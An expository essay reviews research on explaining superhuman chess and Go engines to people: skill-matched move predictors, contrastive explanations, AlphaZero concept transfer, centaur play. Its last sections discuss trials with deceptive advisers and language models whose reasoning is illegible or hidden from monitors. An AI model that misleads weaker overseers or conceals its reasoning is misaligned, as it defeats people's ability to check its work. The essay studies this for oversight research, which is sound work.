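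The filter is based on the assumption that the most useful lesson is whatever slightly stronger players already know. That is plausible, but a player might also learn quickly from a move that stronger players overlook out of habit. Errors in the network's predictions also affect the filter. For example, the network tends to underestimate how often weak players reply close to the last stone.

Chess.com changes which move the engine recommends. PedroPinhata announced in *Game Review Now More Human* that the site's review tool would replace Stockfish with Torch Human, which picks the most humanlike of the strongest moves. This resembles an engine with a cap on surprisal, except that it caps the loss of strength and then picks the most predictable move. In the invented position, it would recommend B if it accepted a four-point loss. The player would get advice that is easier to follow but might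 never see A.

Duolingo, a language-learning company that also teaches chess, limits its reviews to nine key moments per game. It finds mistakes by measuring the drop in expected score, with a draw counting as half a win, and adjusts for the user's level. An extra bishop almost guarantees a win for a grandmaster, but beginners with the same advantage still have close to even chances. Losing that bishop therefore lowers the grandmaster's expected score far more.

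### Moves that people call brilliant

Duolingo, which hired McIlroy-Young, also uses humanlike networks to find brilliant moves. One of its rules counts a user's good move as brilliant if the predicted probabilities of all the good moves in the position add up to a small total. Adding the probabilities avoids rewarding a player for choosing one of many equally attractive moves. The result still depends on which moves count as good. In the invented position, the total is 52% if B is included and 2% if it isn't.

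Another rule selects good, improbable moves that raise the expected score under a humanlike network, because they set the opponent difficult problems. Such a move may succeed because of the opponent's weaknesses, like the traps that chess teams set for the other team's junior.

Chess.com's published criteria rely more on the type of move. CoachJKane explains in *How To Play A Brilliant Move* that a brilliant move is usually a strong sacrifice in a game that is still competitive, and that in an endgame it must also be the only good move. The article only outlines a more complicated algorithm, and it does not mention ratings. Ratings do affect the site's report card, which grades each player against others with the same rating, according to drittman13's *Report Card in Game Review*.

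A label based on sacrifices can differ sharply from one based on surprise. Jeremy Kane, who wrote the criteria for the "brilliant" label, once earned it 12 times in one game by repeatedly offering a rook to force a draw by stalemate. After the first offer or two, a predictor that considered earlier moves would probably have expected the rest.

Researchers have also trained a neural network to recognise moves that people regard as brilliant. Its inputs were a chess engine's output and measurements of the shape of the game tree, the branching set of possible continuations. On a test where half the moves were brilliant, it classified 79% of them all correctly. It was right about 83% of the moves it called brilliant and 75% of the moves it rejected. Brilliant moves are much rarer in real games. If one move in 100 were brilliant and the network's error rates stayed the same, only about one in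 20 of the moves it flagged would be brilliant.

Among moves that a strong engine rated equally, the network was more likely to label a move brilliant if a weaker engine rated it lower. This supports looking for moves that an engine rates high and a model of weaker play rates low, although a weak engine is only a rough substitute for a person.

Explaining a move or finding a similar one later is harder than admiring it, and the descriptions of the Maia, Chess.com and Duolingo tools report no test of whether users learn to do either. Such a test could randomly assign players to reviews filtered by how likely humans are to play each move or to ordinary engine reviews, then compare how well the two groups handle new positions without help.

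## Experiments on explaining a machine's choice to people

With a predictor matched to the player's skill, an explanation can address why the engine chose its move rather than the one the player probably expected. Philosophers call the actual choice the fact and the expected alternative the foil. A contrastive explanation covers only the differences between them. Unlike the explanations in robot planning that correct a person's information, it can help someone who already has all the relevant information, as a chess player does.

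The predictor can match the foil to the player's strength. In the invented position with moves A and B, a player rated 1500 would probably have chosen B, so an explanation of A should compare it with B. A player rated 1900 would probably have found A and may need no explanation. Most existing methods instead take the foil from the machine, often using its second choice. In chess, that would be the engine's second-best move, which may seem as strange to the player as the best one.

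### Anticipating a likely mistake

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested predicted foils on a task that needs no special training. Participants read about a fictional person, such as a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and picked the best of seven exercises for that person. A model of a kinesiologist's judgements supplied the correct answers. A second model, trained on 100 choices by 20 laypeople, predicted the foil, which was the wrong answer that people were most likely to give.

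The AI recommended pilates for Natalie, and the predicted foil (the option people were expected to choose instead) was resistance training. One group read that many people would choose resistance training, that it may build muscle better, and that pilates does more for flexibility. Another group read an ordinary explanation that listed the merits of pilates and mentioned no alternative.

The researchers recruited 800 US adults online and kept 628, after excluding people who seemed careless, distracted or confused. Everyone answered five questions alone, then 14 with their group's form of help, then five more alone. The simulated AI correctly answered 10 of the 14 questions. This design separates three easily confused outcomes: following a recommendation, feeling competent, and doing better later without help.

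| Help with the 14 questions | Later score without help | Wrong advice followed | Felt competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – | lower |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% | higher |
| Contrast with a random foil | 41% | 54% | higher |
| Contrast with a predicted foil | 47% | 58% | higher |
| Contrast with the person's own answer | 43% | 59% | lower |

The later scores are adjusted for how well people did on the first five questions. People who saw predicted foils scored 8 percentage points higher than people who saw ordinary explanations. This difference was statistically significant, but it amounts to less than half a question on a five-question test. People who saw ordinary explanations did not learn significantly more than people who had no help. The extra learning from predicted foils did not reduce accuracy while the AI was helping. Accuracy during that stage was 56% with predicted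 foils and 58% with ordinary explanations, compared with about 31% for people working alone. Someone who copied every AI answer would have scored 71%.

The experiment comes closest to testing prediction itself when it compares predicted foils with random ones. Predicted foils led by 6 points, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise usually suits the fictional person in some way, which may have narrowed the gap.

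People who saw their own answer as the foil did not learn significantly more or less than people who saw predicted foils. They should have learned the most if a more accurate foil always helped. However, they saw the explanation only after committing to an answer, and they got an ordinary explanation whenever they had agreed with the AI, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the foil's accuracy from that of its timing.

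The model of laypeople was also a crude predictor. It was right 69% of the time about which of two exercises a person preferred. It gave everyone the same foil, although people's choices varied widely. It chose the correct exercise about 60% of the time, twice as often as the average person, because of the same majority-vote effect that made Human SL play too well in Go. When its first choice was correct, the researchers used its second choice as the foil.

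An experiment on skill matching would vary only the foil, the move that the engine's choice is compared with. In chess, every participant could see the same engine move. Some would see it compared with the most likely move at their own rating, some with the most likely move at a much higher rating, and some with the engine's second choice. Their results in new positions would show whether matching the foil to a participant's rating makes a difference.

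### When the recommendation is wrong

Contrastive explanations did not reduce over-reliance, which means following wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, 54% to 59% of the answers in each group with AI help matched its suggestion. Some participants would have given those answers anyway, because the simulated AI made the mistakes that the model of laypeople rated most likely, so accuracy is a better measure of the harm. On the questions that the AI got wrong, people without help were right 29% of the time, and people with AI help only 14%.

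The design may have hidden a benefit of comparing two options. Whenever the AI's recommendation was wrong, the foil was also wrong, and Buçinca and colleagues describe it as even worse. This made the AI's option look good by comparison. A contrast can expose a mistaken recommendation only if the foil is better.

Earlier studies had found that people who answer before seeing the AI's advice are less likely to follow it when it is wrong. Here, answering first gave no such protection, perhaps because criticism of someone's own answer is more persuasive. Buçinca and colleagues also cite a more encouraging result from fact-checking, where people relied less on a language model's wrong verdicts when they saw the evidence both for and against a claim.

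How competent participants felt did not correlate with their later scores. Those who trusted the AI more and felt closer to it followed wrong advice somewhat more often, though the correlation was weak (0.22). Predicted foils helped some participants more than others. Participants who scored high on a questionnaire about considering other people's views averaged 52% afterwards, compared with 42% for those who scored low.

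### Showing AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Some chess ideas may be unknown even to the best players and have no name, which makes them hard to explain in writing. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas inside AlphaZero and taught them through examples alone.

They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. These positions probably involve ideas that the program learned late in training. For each one they compared the line AlphaZero preferred with lines it had examined and rejected. At each step of a line, the activity inside the network is a long list of numbers, z. The researchers searched for a list of weights, v, consisting mostly of zeros, such that

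v · z(preferred line) > v · z(rejected line)

at every step. The product v · z multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The weights therefore pick out something that is more present in the preferred line. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They call each such list of weights a concept, and they illustrate it with other positions where the same inequalities hold.

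The first filter kept only concepts that a weaker program could learn. For this student, the researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of the concept's positions and tested it on the rest. In the examples they report, students learned faster from a concept's own positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

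The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, so the filter selects ideas that a weaker machine can learn. A Maia network would have resembled a human student more closely. Training the student on positions that illustrate a concept also improved its choices in random positions, so some of what it learned was general.

The second filter tested novelty. Schut and colleagues fed AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and extracted the main patterns of activity from each set. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than those from the grandmasters' games, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

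A concept that passes may still be a familiar idea that the network stores in an unfamiliar form. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in its deeper ones. Schut and colleagues looked for new concepts in AlphaZero's later layers, where familiar ideas may be similarly hard to recognise.

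Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any label or description of the concepts. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
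| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One puzzle shows how a player's own answer can serve as the foil. The grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then retreated to e3. The resulting position differs only in the advanced pawn, which weakens the black king. In AlphaZero's main line, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight and has the better game. The same sacrifice would lose without the pawn advance.

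The scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, fell on 2 and stayed level on 3. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in nine. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But that standard error looks too small, because puzzle counts that fit the reported totals give a standard error across concepts of at least 0.3.

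The lack of a control group is a bigger problem than chance. The grandmasters may have improved through practice, or because they learned to expect counterintuitive moves from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think that players this experienced look for such moves anyway. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions, as some of the student networks did. Without one, the study, which Schut and colleagues call a proof of concept, shows that elite players can get better at predicting AlphaZero's moves after seeing a few examples, but not how much of the improvement came from the concepts.

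### Written reasons for chess moves

An earlier experiment with weaker players did have control groups. Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, had 60 non-experts play nine short endgames a day for three days. Stockfish defended, and participants had ten moves to win positions that a perfect player could win in fewer than five. The first three and last three games each day were tests without help. In the middle three, the players' help depended on their group:

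- One group had no help.
- Another saw the best move highlighted on the board.
- A third saw the best move and a written reason based on Stockfish's evaluation.
- The last group's reasons could also mention captures, checks and approaching checkmates, which Das and Chernova added by hand.

At the time, Stockfish evaluated a position by adding up more than 100 weighted factors, such as the number of available moves and the danger to the king. The researchers' program found the factors that counted most for the recommended move and inserted them into a prewritten sentence. It also warned players who proposed a move from the worst third of those available. The warnings depended on the move the player proposed, but the program had no model of what a player of a given strength would do.

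The group with the fullest reasons won significantly more of the test games than the groups with no help or only highlighted moves. Its moves also had a significantly better average rank among all legal moves, but only compared with the group with no help. Neither highlighted moves alone nor reasons based only on Stockfish's factors produced a measurable benefit over unaided practice, though with about 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed moderate effects. The two groups that received reasons did not differ significantly from each other, so it is unclear whether the added facts helped.

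Players' ratings of their own improvement again diverged from their performance. On the first two days, players given reasons based only on Stockfish's factors rated their improvement higher than the unaided group did, but they did not play significantly better. The group with the fullest reasons rated its improvement higher than the unaided group did on all three days, and it did perform better.

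### Commentary by language models

Stockfish has since replaced its list of factors with a neural network, so a program can no longer use those factors to explain a move. Language models can write much richer explanations, but they often describe the board wrongly. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026) asked six models to explain 325 moves to an intermediate player. They split each commentary into small claims, such as that a queen attacks a bishop, and had a language model check the claims with chess software. For 125 of the moves, they also counted how many points from expert annotations the commentary covered. Four of the models wrote commentary both with and without access to an engine and other chess tools.

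| Model | False claims, no tools | False claims, with tools | Expert points covered, no tools | Expert points covered, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 6.7% | 58.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.6% | 30.1% | 53.2% |

Tools reduced errors for every model, but even the best commentary left out about two-fifths of the experts' points. Gemini's coverage fell with tools because it reached its tool-call limit on 25 of the 125 moves and wrote nothing for them. Without tools, GPT-5.4 rarely recognised bad moves. With an engine it almost always did, because it could read the engine's verdict, but it covered no more of the experts' reasons than it had without one. Newer models may do better, but commentary can judge a move correctly and still not explain why it is good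 or bad.

The true error rates may be higher than the table suggests. Four players rated between 1800 and 2200 reviewed 50 of the claims. They agreed with 83% to 94% of the checker's rejections but with only 14% to 57% of its approvals. However, the sample included only 15 approvals, and the checker also sometimes rejected true claims.

A language model that judges commentary without checking individual claims is even less reliable. Hebbar and colleagues describe one that gave 4.9 out of 5 to a commentary with errors in two of its three main claims. Across 1,948 commentaries, the judge's scores reflected differences between models but did not separate accurate from inaccurate commentary by the same model. Fluent explanations can presumably mislead human readers in the same way, especially those who cannot check them.

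Human commentary also needs checking. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, a 2026 paper on training commentary models, describes a collection of about 25,000 annotated moves from books and online forums, of which only 10,000 passed a filter for quality and agreement with an engine.

Another way to make explanations more accurate is to start with a stronger player. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, connected a small language model to a Leela network. Their system, QUEEN, analyses the positions after its top candidate moves and combines the results into an explanation of why one move is best and the others are worse. The researchers then trained it to produce such explanations directly. After seven rounds, its estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to that of a typical grandmaster in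 online blitz.

QUEEN explains a move by contrasting it with alternatives that it rates as promising, which may not include the mistake that would tempt a beginner. Bhaskar and colleagues assess the explanations by the system's playing strength, its results on tactical puzzles and a language model's rating of their coherence, all of which could improve without readers learning anything.

An accurate explanation may also be too vague to use. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) argues that named chess concepts, such as king safety, often lack the detail a player needs to carry out a plan. A player told that a move improves king safety may still not know what to play next.

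Hebbar and colleagues used Maia-2, a skill-matched predictor of human moves, only to choose test material. For each of 100 positions, they asked for one commentary on the engine's best move and another on a mistake that Maia-2 predicted people would make. Each pair supplies a fact (the best move) and a foil (the predicted mistake), but each commentary covered only one move. The researchers note that how important a point is depends on the reader's level, and they did not test whether readers found the commentary useful.

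*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) presents LLAMIA, a system that generates commentary explaining a move in light of the player's rating, earlier moves and remaining time. A language model scores the commentary, and the same scores serve as the reward in training, so a high score may partly reflect that model's biases. The player's rating can help the system work out why a weak player made a move, but the system doesn't account for the reader's rating, so a beginner and a grandmaster reading about the same game would get the same commentary.

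## Records of Go professionals and of humans playing with engines

Professional Go players have studied engines for about a decade, and researchers can score their moves from before and after they started. There are also records of chess games in which people and engines play on the same side. These records cover far more play than the study of four grandmasters did. But researchers did not randomly assign players to use engines, so changes in play may have other causes.

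### Professional Go since AlphaGo

The longest record holds more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, scored each move by how much win probability it lost compared with a superhuman Go program's preferred move. They also counted novel moves, those that did not occur in the earlier record. After AlphaGo appeared, professionals made significantly better decisions and played novel moves more often. Novel moves also became more closely linked to good decisions.

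A move can be new to the record without being the player's own idea. The first professional to copy an engine's opening move in an official game would score well on both novelty and quality. Copying probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because moves that differed from the program's choice improved too. But a player who copies a good opening may reach positions where several moves are nearly as good as the best one.

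In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) had earlier used the same kind of score to study what players learned from. They analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. From March 2016, players could study AlphaGo's moves. After the open-source engine Leela Zero came out in October 2017, they could also enter any position and see the engine's win probability for each candidate move and its reply to any alternative.

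The average move lost 3.5 points of win probability. In the first 50 moves of a game, the loss barely fell after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol but fell markedly after Leela Zero's release. Moves 51 to 140 showed no visible improvement in either period. Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that players learned from seeing the engines' reasoning and not from their moves alone.

The timing also fits other explanations. Leela Zero gave players practically unlimited examples and immediate feedback on their own games. By then they had also had 19 months to absorb AlphaGo's ideas. Any of these could have produced the improvement even if players didn't understand the reasons for the engine's moves.

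Shin, Kim and Kim scored the moves with Leela Zero, one of the engines the players were studying, so players who learned to choose the moves it rates highly would seem to improve even where its ratings were wrong. The score does respond to engine help, however. A 13-year-old professional who confessed to using an engine in an online match in 2020 lost an average of 1.02 points per move in the first 50 moves of that match, compared with 2.35 in other games.

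Comparisons between players are better evidence of cause than comparisons between dates. Shin, Kim and Kim found no improvement among professionals who were doing military service when the engines became available. This suggests access to engines mattered, although conscripts presumably also had less time for study and practice. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found larger improvements among younger players and in countries with more exposure to AI. A worldwide change, such as faster time limits, would not easily explain that pattern, but better coaching in the same countries might.

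A longer record shows how a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on each other in professional games from 1980 to 2026. The researchers added a stone at random, recorded how KataGo's forecast of who would own each area changed, and repeated this many times. They counted areas whose forecasts shifted together as linked, with closer areas weighted more heavily, and called the overall strength of these links tension. When tension is high, a player can't settle one fight without affecting several others.

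Tension was higher in games after 2016 than before, but the rise began before AlphaGo. The yearly figures stayed roughly level until 2007, began to climb after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above their old level. Cerioli and colleagues point out that the climb coincided with early successes of programs such as Crazy Stone, which judged positions by playing out many random games. Those programs are an unlikely cause, because they reached only strong amateur level and few players took much notice, as Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020) recall in *The Game Is Not over Yet*. Something else was probably already changing professional play, and AlphaGo may have accelerated it.

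### Memorised moves and understanding

Memorisation would produce gains in the first 50 moves and none afterwards, because openings recur while later positions are almost always new. Cerioli and colleagues cite two studies that fit this account. One found that players were converging on fewer patterns, and the other found that openings changed fastest soon after AlphaGo and then stabilised. These results are compatible with the rise in novel moves, since a move is novel only until other players adopt it.

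Professionals seem to have learned to reach engine-like positions without learning to play them as well as an engine. Tension in their recent games is only slightly below that in Leela Zero's. But Cerioli and colleagues found that in balanced positions, human errors become steadily more frequent through the late middlegame, while tournament engines' errors stay rare. In the terms used for single moves, engine openings have become more predictable to professionals, but they still find the resulting positions hard to continue.

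Egri-Nagy and Törmänen explain how a player can study an engine's analysis at length and still not understand its move. The analysis shows a win probability, sometimes an estimated score, and the predicted line of play. This helps most when the player could have thought of the idea but missed a key move later in the line. More often, the engine's choice depends on its evaluation of the whole board, which is hard to put into words.

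Strong players can also lose to an engine without making any mistake large enough to study, because each of their moves may be good and each of the engine's slightly better. One remedy is to memorise long sequences that engines rate as even and learn which whole-board positions they suit. This reduces the losses, but a single unexpected reply can leave the player with no idea how to continue. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen also see more players copying engine moves without properly understanding them, and suspect that new dogmas are replacing old ones.

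KataGo's Human SL network, which takes the date of a game as an input, could help measure how far this has gone. A researcher could use it to compare how likely a professional would be to play an engine's move in 2015 and in 2022. A large rise would show that players had adopted the idea. To find out whether they understood it, the researcher could look at games in which the opponent left the usual sequence and check whether the players who used the idea kept their advantage.

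New kinds of analysis may explain more than win probability does. *The cost of passing* (2022) proposes measuring how much a player would lose by skipping a turn. A threat can hardly change the win probability but greatly increase the loss from skipping the next turn, so this measure reveals threats and defences that ordinary win-probability graphs miss. It shows how urgent a turn is, but not why one move is better than another.

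*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) addresses that second question by stating what becomes true after the preferred move but not after an alternative. It mainly tests whether the ideas it finds separate good positions from bad ones. An idea can pass this test even if it isn't why the engine chose the move, though that may not matter to a player who can use the idea.

### Humans and engines on the same side

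A human and an engine playing as one side are often called a centaur. Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, introduced this form of play in June 1998 with a match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each player could consult a computer during the games. The match ended 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers. Kasparov later wrote that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. The result fits that explanation, but six games are too few to confirm it.

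In June 2005 Playchess.com hosted a "freestyle" chess tournament, which allowed any combination of people and computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three computers, ahead of teams that included strong grandmasters. The amateurs' US ratings were 1685 and about 1400. Without a computer, a player rated 1685 would expect to score less than 1% of the points against a grandmaster rated 2500. Stephen and Cramton describe how they won the $10,000 first prize in *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*.

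Kasparov credited the two amateurs' skill at directing their computers to look deeply into the right positions, and concluded that a good process could matter more than a strong player. The tournament shows that grandmaster strength wasn't necessary to win, but measuring how much the amateurs added would have required entering the same programs on the same three computers without them. Kasparov also noted that Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong human with an ordinary laptop, which is better evidence that people could still add strength in 2005.

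Engines have improved enormously since then, and the best recent evidence comes from correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the international federation allows them to use engines. Players could once win events by large margins. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, an article by a veteran player, reports that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. The article's author won a North American event in 1996 with nine more.

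By contrast, most games in the 32nd world championship, which ended in October 2022, must have been draws. According to the forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, nobody except the last-placed player won or lost more than two games. Some of the few losses may not reflect the quality of play, because the last-placed player lost games in positions that the engine Stockfish rated as even, and one commenter suspected special circumstances.

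Draws become more common as unaided players improve, so more draws do not prove that the human partners have become useless. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that 75% of the games in the first world championship match, in 1886, had a winner. In Magnus Carlsen's five title matches, fewer than 25% of the slow games did.

A high draw rate makes a human contribution very hard to detect. Suppose a skilled human working with an engine wins 7% of games, loses 3% and draws the rest against the same engine playing alone. The team scores 52%, an advantage of about 14 rating points. This advantage would reach twice its standard error only after about 250 games, far more than one player gets in a championship. A direct test would match human-engine teams against unaided engines with equal computing power, starting from unbalanced positions to produce fewer draws.

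### What the human partner could add

A person who plays worse than the engine could still improve the team in three ways. The first is by choosing between engines when they disagree, which helps only if the person chooses better than a simple rule would. If the stronger engine is right in 70% of disagreements, a person who picks the right side 65% of the time does worse than someone who always follows that engine. Weaker players may also prefer the weaker engine because its moves look more familiar. Researchers could test this with a skill-matched predictor by checking whether people side with whichever move has the lower surprisal at their rating.

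A person can also direct the analysis, which doesn't require better judgement than the engine's. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen did this to produce near-perfect Go games by hand. When an engine rated several moves as about equal, they could restart its search or examine one of the moves for longer. Sometimes a better move emerged only after millions of simulations. The person contributes by noticing where more computation might change the answer. This seems the most plausible role for a correspondence player with days to spend on a move, though a program could take over much of it.

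The person's remaining role is to veto moves that look wrong, which is difficult when the engine is very strong. As an invented example, suppose the engine makes one bad move in 100, which loses 10 points of win probability. A person vetoes 80% of the bad moves and only 5% of the sound ones, but replaces each vetoed sound move with one that is 3 points worse.

| Over 100 moves (invented figures) | Engine with 1 bad move | Adviser with 10 bad moves |
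|---|---|---|
| Points saved by vetoing bad moves | 8 | 80 |
| Points lost by vetoing sound moves | 15 | 14 |
| Net effect of the vetoes | −7 | +66 |

This person is good at telling bad moves from sound ones, but their vetoes still make the strong engine's play worse. They would have to veto fewer than 2.7% of the sound moves to break even. If the adviser were less reliable, or dishonest, the same vetoes would help a great deal. How readily someone should reject strange moves therefore depends on how often the adviser is wrong, which a weaker player has trouble judging.

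Experienced players may reject far too much of a program's advice. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024), people played Diplomacy with advice from a program called PHOLUS. Experienced players accepted only 6.4% of its suggested moves and 3.4% of its suggested messages. Novices followed the advice more often, and with it they could outperform experienced players. In five games where novices received both kinds of advice, only one player in total was eliminated, whereas three or four usually are in each game. Five games are a small sample, but they suggest that novices can gain from advice that experts dismiss.

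### Advice from stronger players who may be lying

In late 2023, volunteers on the forum LessWrong played a game they called Deception Chess to test whether a weak chess player can benefit from strong advisers when some of them are dishonest. The player faced a computer opponent and discussed moves in a chat with three stronger players. One wanted the player to win, and the other two secretly wanted the player to lose. The advisers could not use engines. The organiser completed only two games.

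| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | rated very roughly 800 to 900 | new to chess |
| Advisers | rated very roughly 1500 to 1600 | rated about 1900 |
| Computer opponent | rated perhaps 1200 to 1300 | nominally rated 1400, probably weaker |
| Result | win | loss |
| Player's view of the advisers | 70% sure that one of the liars was honest | sure of one liar, 90% sure of the other when told there were two |

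The first player won while trusting a dishonest adviser. For much of the game, the dishonest advisers recommended good moves to gain trust. One of them talked the player out of a queen move that the honest adviser had mistakenly supported. Later the honest adviser suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning endgame. The others distrusted the sacrifice, and the player chose another move. The advice was sound, but the player's position was good enough that rejecting it did not matter.

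In the second game, the honest adviser called one capture a horrible blunder. The player, short of time, captured anyway and won a rook but lost the queen. Confusion about chess notation had already caused at least one unintended move. The player could not follow more than a move or two of analysis, so the advisers argued mostly from general principles. The liars could do this as easily as the honest adviser, who found it harder to show why a particular suggestion was right.

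The wider gap in skill may explain the loss, but so may the time pressure, the notation or chance. Neither player tried the same game with three honest advisers or without advisers, so the trials cannot show how much the dishonesty hurt their play. The advisers were also only club players. Two games can reveal ways the arrangement fails, but they are too few to estimate how often it fails.

*AI debate* describes a related trial that gave readers more time. One person wrote arguments for two imaginary AI advisers, one honest and one deceptive. Three readers, rated from about 1450 to 2100 on different scales, each read a fixed debate and chose between two moves. All three picked the deceptive adviser's move, although the two moves were close in strength. The weakest reader first leaned towards the honest adviser, then switched because its supporting line, though correct, was too long to check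 and made the adviser look deceptive.

That reader then questioned a second pair of advisers about another position. The honest adviser's move gave White an advantage worth about two pawns, and the deceptive adviser's move gave Black an equally large one. The reader had also thought of two moves that would have kept the game level. After asking several questions and bluffing that they would ignore both advisers, the reader was 75% confident in the deceptive one and played its move, which was worse than ignoring all the advice.

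The reader accepted the deceptive adviser's claim that one pawn capture would fail for Black, and never asked the honest adviser about it. The reader asked only about replies they already considered dangerous. Even after seeing the engine's analysis, the reader could not tell why Black was winning six moves later.

Someone who has to approve moves beyond their own strength could try to correct for this blind spot by using a predictor set to a higher rating. The predictor could list the replies stronger opponents would consider, and the person could ask each adviser separately about every reply. This would draw attention to disagreements the person might otherwise miss, but it would not show which adviser was right. A trial would therefore have to measure whether people made better choices as well as whether they asked better questions.

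## Language models trained to be followed by weaker models

A chess player who cannot follow an adviser's analysis must either trust or reject it, and people who check the work of language models can face the same choice. Many current models write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer, and some of this text is hard for people or other models to use. Researchers have therefore begun to train models whose reasoning a weaker model can continue or check, and to measure how much accuracy the models lose as a result.

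### Reasoning that others cannot follow

Developers train most reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the text that led to correct answers more likely. The reward doesn't depend on whether anyone else could follow that text. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) cites an early example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers found that its reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages.

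Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, used an AI judge to look for meaningless text in models' reasoning, according to *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026). *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) cites Jose's work for the possibility that the unreadable text helps make these models capable. If so, forcing a model to reason readably would also make it reason worse.

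A capable AI judge may understand text that a weaker reader would not, so Roytburg and colleagues tested reasoning directly on weak models. They collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate science questions and logic puzzles from law school entrance exams. They cut each piece short at many points and asked two small models to finish it from each cut. The score is the small models' average accuracy across the cuts, so it resembles the continuation score for a chess move.

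There is only weak evidence that stronger models write less useful reasoning. The study reports a correlation of −0.39 between a model's own accuracy and the usefulness score, but across the 12 overall rankings the correlation is only about −0.17, which could easily arise by chance. The two most accurate models, both versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, ranked 11th and 9th for usefulness, while the next two, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, ranked 1st and 3rd. Length correlated more strongly with usefulness, at 0.68, and models that wrote more left fewer steps for the weaker model to fill in.

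Roytburg and colleagues also asked small models to judge whether reasoning was correct. In mathematics, the small models raised fewer false alarms about reasoning from models that had scored well for usefulness (a correlation of about 0.9). In graduate science, the link disappeared after an adjustment for length, probably because the small models did not know the relevant facts. Reasoning that small models can continue therefore also tends to be reasoning they can check when each step follows from what is on the page, but less so when checking requires outside knowledge.

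A more recent example comes from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on simple games without instructions, describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* how Astra kept track of these games in an algebraic shorthand of its own. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists changes to the lengths of two coloured mechanisms. Astra wrote this in visible notes that it carried from turn to turn, and ARC Prize worked out their meaning. It has seen similar shorthand from other models.

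The visible notes were also only part of Astra's reasoning, so making their shorthand easier to read would not have revealed the rest. At the highest effort setting, Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its notes. It scored 98.6% in a second setup, which preserved reasoning that ARC Prize could not see and also condensed long conversations.

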